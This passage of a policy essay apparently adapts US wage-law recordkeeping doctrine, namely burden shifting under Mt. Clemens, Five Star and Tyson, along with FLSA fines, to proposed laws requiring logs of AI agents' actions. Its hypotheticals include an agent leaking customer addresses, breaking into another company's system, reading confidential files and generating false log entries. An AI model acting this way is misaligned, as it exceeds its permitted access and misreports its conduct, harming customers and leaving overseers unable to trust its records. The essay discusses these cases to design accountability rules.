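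The FLSA normally doubles the award, which would bring the $13,500 to $27,000. The added sum is called "liquidated damages" and compensates for late payment. A court can reduce or refuse it if the employer shows that it acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds to think its conduct was lawful.

Workers must still prove that they did work they weren't paid for, which can be difficult. The Court allowed estimates of damages only when the harm was certain and its size was not. The pottery workers had claimed up to 56 minutes a day, the whole difference between their clock times and their paid time. They lost most of that claim because they couldn't show that they were working throughout. The Court did count walking and preparation as work. A year later, Congress excluded most such time from the FLSA but didn't change the rule on proof.

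The rule applies even if the employer honestly misunderstood what counted as work. It settles what the employer owes, and an employer who loses under it may still pay less than he would have owed if he had kept good records. If a shop assistant worked 55 hours but can only vouch for 50, the employer keeps the pay for the other five.

### Filling the gap with witnesses and averages

Testimony from a few workers can supply the evidence for many. *United States Department of Labor v. Five Star Automatic Fire Protection, L.L.C* (2021), a case in the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, involved a sprinkler company in El Paso whose 53 construction workers wrote down their own hours. The official shift ran from 7:00 to 3:30. Six former employees testified that they had to arrive by 6:45 to load the trucks, that foremen drove the trucks back after 3:30, and that their supervisor had told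 them either not to record this time or that the company wouldn't pay for it.

The Labor Department's investigator added 15 minutes a day for laborers and 45 for foremen, leaving out days when a worker's timesheets showed work only at the company's own premises. The company answered with a chart of work assignments that its president had compiled from memory. The trial court found the chart unreliable and awarded all 53 workers a total of $121,687.37 in back wages and an equal amount in liquidated damages. The Fifth Circuit upheld the award, although only 11% of the workers had testified.

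Five Star also complained that nobody had explained what adequate records would look like. The court replied that the question was whether the records let employees show the work they had done, not whether the company had followed some recordkeeping standard. The same approach would be valuable for agents, because a shop whose log contained every field in the AIMS draft but not the amount of a refund couldn't escape the rule by citing the draft.

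Workers have also used observational studies to reconstruct missing records. *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo*, a 2016 U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned an Iowa pork plant that had never recorded how long each employee took to put on and remove protective gear. An expert for the workers made 744 video observations and calculated averages of 18 minutes a day in two departments and 21.25 minutes in the third, where workers slaughtered the hogs.

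A second expert added these averages to the hours Tyson had recorded. An employee in the slaughter department with 39.125 recorded hours over six days would get 2.125 hours for the gear, less one hour that Tyson had already paid for it, for a total of 40.25 hours. Tyson would owe that employee a quarter of an hour of overtime. With 38 recorded hours, the total would be 39.125, and Tyson would owe nothing. The average therefore determined both who had a claim and how much it was worth. Under this method, 212 employees had no claim. The experts' figures supported about $6.7 million, and the jury awarded about $2.9 million.

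The Court allowed this because each employee could have used the same study in an individual suit. The employees worked in one plant, did similar work and came under one pay policy. The Court contrasted them with 1.5 million Walmart employees who alleged discrimination by many managers, so one worker's experience proved little about another's.

### Almost no fines for bad records

The FLSA makes it unlawful to break the recordkeeping rules or to knowingly make a record that is false in an important respect. For a willful violation, prosecutors can seek a fine of up to $10,000 and, for someone with a previous conviction under the Act, up to six months in prison. The Division can also ask a court to order an employer to keep proper records.

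The Division generally can't fine an employer for bad records. According to the Department of Labor (2026), the Division can fine an employer up to $2,515 for a repeated or willful minimum wage or overtime violation, but the only FLSA fine listed for records, up to $1,313, concerns people who work at home. The same table shows that Congress has allowed fines for recordkeeping failures under other laws. An employer that fails to keep the required records of lie detector tests can be fined up to $26,262, and a farm labor contractor that breaks any rule of the migrant worker law, including those on wage records, can be fined up to $3,126.

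GAO's *Changes Needed To Deter Violations Of Fair Labor Standards Act* (1981) examined what employers did when there were no fines. The Division's investigators filled in questionnaires on 4,022 cases that closed in June 1979 and involved employers who owed money. They reported record violations in 49% of the cases, and in 244 they saw signs that the employer had falsified or hidden records. One investigator described an employer who stopped keeping payroll records after a first investigation.

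Employers often saved money by keeping bad records. In 323 cases with record violations, the Division settled for less than its investigators thought employers owed, or for nothing. Those employers paid $344,283 of an estimated $982,197, or 35%, and more than half of the workers received no money. These were the worst outcomes in the sample, and many other employers with poor records paid in full. But the burden-shifting rule had been in force for 33 years by then and hadn't prevented these settlements. The rule helps only if a case might go to trial, and the Division had trouble finding workers who would testify. In a case against a restaurant owner in Fort Worth, the judge awarded back pay only to workers who testified or were named by witnesses, and the total was less than a tenth of what the Division had asked for.

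GAO recommended civil fines for record violations. Congress added fines for repeated or willful wage violations, which took effect in 1990, but none for record violations. Morra (1992), in *Minimum Wages & Overtime Pay*, told a House subcommittee that the problem continued, citing record violations in 46 of 53 cases that GAO sampled in 1985 and in 95 of 305 that the Labor Department's inspector general reviewed for fiscal 1989. GAO now lists its recommendation as closed and not implemented. The 1979 percentages are far too old to describe employers today, and a result like the one in Fort Worth looks less likely after *Five Star*, but the law still has no civil fines for record violations.

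### Does it pay to break the rules?

Stansbury (2021), in *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA*, compared what firms save by underpaying workers with what they can expect to pay if the Division catches them. A firm that cares only about money will comply if

probability of detection × cost per dollar of unpaid wages > 1.

If a firm caught underpaying workers only has to repay the wages it owes, it would need to be certain of getting caught to have a financial incentive to comply. Stansbury used Labor Department data on about 148,000 cases since 2005 to estimate the actual cost to firms.

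| Firm and outcome | Cost of underpaying by $1,000 | Detection needed for compliance to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Typical first violation | $1,003 | 99.7% |
| First violation, willful, median fine | $1,140 | 88% |
| Same, plus liquidated damages | $2,140 | 47% |
| Repeated and willful, median fine | $1,290 | 78% |
| Repeated and willful, very high fine, plus liquidated damages | $5,860 | 17% |

For some firms the chance of an inspection in a given year may be as low as 2%, even in industries with many violations. Prosecution added almost nothing to the risk, since there were only ten convictions for minimum wage or overtime violations from 2005 to 2016. The model leaves out reputation and conscience, which lead many employers to comply. Private lawsuits can also cost more than a Division investigation because courts usually award liquidated damages.

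Little since 2021 has strengthened the incentive. The maximum fine has risen from $2,014 to $2,515, but only to match inflation. In June 2025 the Division told its staff to stop seeking liquidated damages in cases that haven't gone to court, so the rows without those damages are again more realistic for its investigations.

Poor records weaken the incentive to comply, because a firm may not have to repay everything it underpaid. At the 35% repayment rate that GAO found in its worst group of cases, a firm that underpaid workers by $1,000 would repay $350 and keep $650, even if the Division caught it every time.

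### Proposed fines and the employers' case

Democrats in Congress have proposed to fill the gap. Senator Patty Murray's *Wage Theft Prevention and Wage Recovery Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would allow fines of up to $1,000 per affected employee for record violations, or $5,000 if the violation is repeated or willful. A warehouse with 50 packers and no time records could owe $50,000 the first time. The bill would also write a version of the *Mt. Clemens* rule into the statute and require the Labor Department to refer for prosecution any employer that willfully falsified records, underpaid workers and retaliated against them. The Senate sent the bill to committee on June 24, 2026. It is unlikely to pass soon because none of its original sponsors is a Republican.

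The House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *LET'S Protect Workers Act* (2025) would set a maximum penalty of $2,500 and treat a missing record as a continuing violation until the employer fixes it or the three-year retention period ends. The continuing-violation provision responds to a 2012 workplace safety case, in which a court held that a failure to record an injury ended a few days after the injury. Inspectors then had only six months to find the violation, although employers had to keep the records for five years. A law on agent logs should include the same provision, since an inspector may first ask for a log long after the company failed to make it.

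When Congress considered similar bills in 2010, Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, argued against such fines. In its *Legislative Alert* (2010), the firm warned that a company could be fined because an investigator disputed the accuracy of its timesheets, because it couldn't get two years of payroll records from Los Angeles to Nashville in 72 hours, or because an employee forgot to clock in, even if it had paid everyone correctly. The firm also objected that the fines would fund further enforcement, which would give the Division a reason to look for small mistakes.

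The warning about trivial slips is fair, and it applies even more to agents, because software that makes a formatting error will repeat it thousands of times. A regulator could warn a company first and fine it only for missing facts needed to tell whether an action was authorized. At $1,000 per missing session, a company that ran an agent 10,000 times a day would owe $10 million if its logger failed for one day. It would be more sensible to fine companies per day of missing logs, in proportion to their size, and to exempt those that notice a breakdown and report it promptly.

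A false log deserves a heavier penalty than a missing one. Otherwise a company that has lost its records would have an incentive to invent some. Under an obstruction statute that Congress passed after the Enron scandal, anyone who falsifies or destroys a record to impede a federal investigation already faces up to 20 years in prison, and that includes an agent's log. But the statute doesn't require anyone to keep a log, and it applies only to people who act deliberately. If a model generates a false entry and no employee knows about it, nobody has committed the crime. The law would need to impose a separate duty on companies to keep their logs accurate.

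### Who saw what the agent did?

Burden shifting works for wages because the worker can supply the first evidence. She knows roughly when she started and finished, can testify to it, and has a reason to complain. The shop's AI returns agent has lost no money and can't testify about what it did, so someone else has to supply the first evidence.

| What the agent did | Who might have evidence | What that evidence leaves out |
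|---|---|---|
| Refused a valid refund | The customer, with her receipt and messages | The agent's instructions |
| Paid an invoice twice | The bank and the supplier | Whether anyone approved the second payment |
| Canceled another passenger's booking | The passenger and the airline | Who instructed the agent |
| Rejected a job applicant | The applicant, with a rejection email | Whether software decided, and how it treated other applicants |
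| Broke into another company's system | The victim, if it kept its own log | Which company ran the agent |
| Sent customers' addresses to an outside website | Perhaps nobody | Almost everything |

Customers can sometimes do this well. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. It wrongly told him that he could apply for the discount after the trip. He had taken a screenshot, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. Most people don't take screenshots. The sprinkler workers had repeated the same routine for months and could describe a typical day, but a customer who phones an AI agent may have only her memory of one short call.

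Bank and payment records are more reliable than memory. If the payment service's records show a $130 refund to a stranger and the shop cannot produce a log, a court could reasonably infer that nobody approved the refund. The shop could rebut that inference with an email from the manager who approved it. This situation is close to *Mt. Clemens* because the payment is certain and only its circumstances are in doubt.

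If many customers brought claims, an expert could copy the method in *Tyson* and test the agent. Suppose the shop has lost its logs but the same software version still exists. The expert runs it on 744 realistic requests that meet the shop's refund policy, and it refuses 9% of them. If the shop received 20,000 such requests last year, the agent probably wrongly refused about 1,800. But the test can't identify those customers. Everybody at the pork plant put on protective gear, so the average was evidence about each of them, whereas a 9% error rate makes it unlikely that any particular customer was wrongly refused. The estimate would be more useful to a regulator deciding how much money the shop should set aside for refunds than to a customer in an individual lawsuit.

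### Actions that nobody outside knows about

When a time record is missing, the employer usually agrees that the employee worked there and disputes only her hours. When an agent log is missing, it may be unclear whether the agent did anything at all, and *Mt. Clemens* does not ease the claimant's burden of proving that it did.

A logging law could make the first step easier. The claimant would have to show that she suffered a loss, that the company's agent had the access needed to cause it at the time, and that she had some reason to suspect this company. The company would then have to produce the log or other evidence. Suppose 400 people start receiving fraudulent messages at email addresses that each of them created only for use with one shop. The shop's list of agents shows that an agent called "returns-2" could read those addresses and send messages. If the shop has no log, it would have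 to explain the leak with other evidence, such as server records that show a break-in.

This version of the rule will sometimes make a company pay for something its agent didn't do. Requiring a specific link to the company, such as the special addresses, should keep these mistakes rare. It would be too harsh to presume that an agent caused any loss it could have caused, because an agent with broad access could have caused almost any loss.

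An agent that reads confidential files it was supposed to leave alone, or slightly overcharges a customer who never checks, may harm people who never find out. A presumption has no effect until somebody makes a claim, so these cases depend on inspectors, who need a way to notice that a log is incomplete. One simple test is to compare the logs with the model provider's bill. Providers usually charge by the token, so they have to count usage even when they have promised to store no text. If a shop paid for 300 million tokens in November and its logs show only 200 million, an inspector would know to ask about the rest.

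Employees are the other likely source of evidence. The witnesses in *Five Star* were former staff, and a technician told to switch off logging may be the only person outside management who knows about it. The FLSA forbids employers to retaliate against workers who complain. A logging law should likewise protect people who report missing logs, even if they have lost nothing themselves.

### Presumptions, sanctions and fines

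Europe already has a rule that somewhat resembles burden shifting. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, that they place on the market after December 8, 2026. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can still try to prove otherwise. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

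The law firm CMS describes the presumption for withheld evidence as a departure from existing law, and expects it may tempt manufacturers to disclose material in bulk. With agent logs, that could mean handing a claimant thousands of sessions. The Directive partly addresses this by letting courts require the evidence in an accessible and understandable form if the cost is proportionate.

The larger weakness is that a manufacturer that keeps no logs might avoid this presumption, because it has none at its disposal. A separate presumption applies if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question. The Directive's introductory recitals give the example of a product that lacks a logging function the law requires. That example covers software that can't log, but not necessarily cases where a company switched logging off or deleted the files.

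The Directive also covers only some kinds of harm to individuals: injury, property damage, and the loss of data they don't use for work. Someone whose family photos were deleted by a personal assistant could claim under it. A customer who was wrongly refused $130 couldn't, and neither could a business that paid an invoice twice. The shop that deployed the returns agent would usually not be liable under the Directive either, unless it had built the software or substantially modified it.

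Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, US federal courts can penalize a party that loses electronic evidence after failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it for a current or expected lawsuit. A judge can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side, but can tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavorable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. The rule doesn't apply to a log that never existed. The committee that drafted the current version also noted that a separate legal duty to keep records doesn't necessarily mean that a party had to preserve them for a lawsuit, so a logging statute would have to require that explicitly.

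The EU's AI Act relies on fines. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, a provider or deployer that fails to keep the required logs could owe up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the limit, so a shop with a turnover of €2 million could owe at most €60,000. The maximum for giving the authorities misleading information is only €7.5 million or 1%. Misleading them should carry the higher maximum, although an authority might be able to treat a false log as a breach of the logging duty as well.

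| Tool | Works if the company never made a log? | Works without a victim who sues? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption modeled on *Mt. Clemens* | Yes | No | Deployer |
| EU product liability rules | Only in some cases | No | Mainly the manufacturer |
| US sanctions for lost evidence | No | No | The party that lost it |
| EU AI Act fines | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes | Whichever company had the duty |

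Among the remedies for missing logs, a presumption against the deployer best preserves the incentive to keep them. Suppose a log would prove that an agent had wrongly withheld $4,800 from customers, who would have only a 20% chance of winning without it. Deleting the log cuts the deployer's expected payout to $960, a saving of $3,840. If inspectors had a 2% chance of catching the deletion, a fine would have to exceed $192,000 to make it unprofitable. A presumption that lets the customers win when the log is missing removes the saving without any inspectors, and the amount at stake scales with the harm.

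A presumption doesn't help when nobody notices the harm, so a logging law also needs fines. For most employers, the FLSA has had the presumption without the fines since 1946, and GAO's findings suggest that this wasn't enough even for workers who knew what they had lost. Fines matter more for AI agents because so many of the people affected won't know they were harmed.

### Shops that never held the log

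The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Mt. Clemens* depends on the employer being able to record the hours. A florist who rents an agent for $50 a month may never have seen its log. If the provider deleted the log or offered no way to export it, a presumption against the florist would penalize the florist for the provider's failure.

The customer still shouldn't have to work out which of several companies lost the record. The florist could pay her and then recover the money from the provider. The EU Directive gives companies that share liability a similar right against each other. In practice a florist won't sue a software company over $130, so the statute could let a regulator bring such claims together on behalf of all a provider's customers. It should also prevent providers from excluding these claims in their standard contracts, which a small shop has no power to negotiate.

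Regulators should apply a different test for fines. A florist who chose a service that promised complete logs, and who checked once that the export worked, has done what a small business reasonably can, so the regulator should fine the provider instead. A business that lets an agent move money without arranging for anyone to keep a log is responsible for that choice and should be fined. If the law excused that business too, companies would soon make sure they never had a log.

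Even with these protections, a fault in one provider's software could expose a small shop to claims based on estimates from thousands of customers at once. A limit modeled on the FLSA's good-faith exception would still require the shop to compensate customers for their actual losses, as far as those can be estimated, but the shop wouldn't pay double if it had taken reasonable steps to get the logs.
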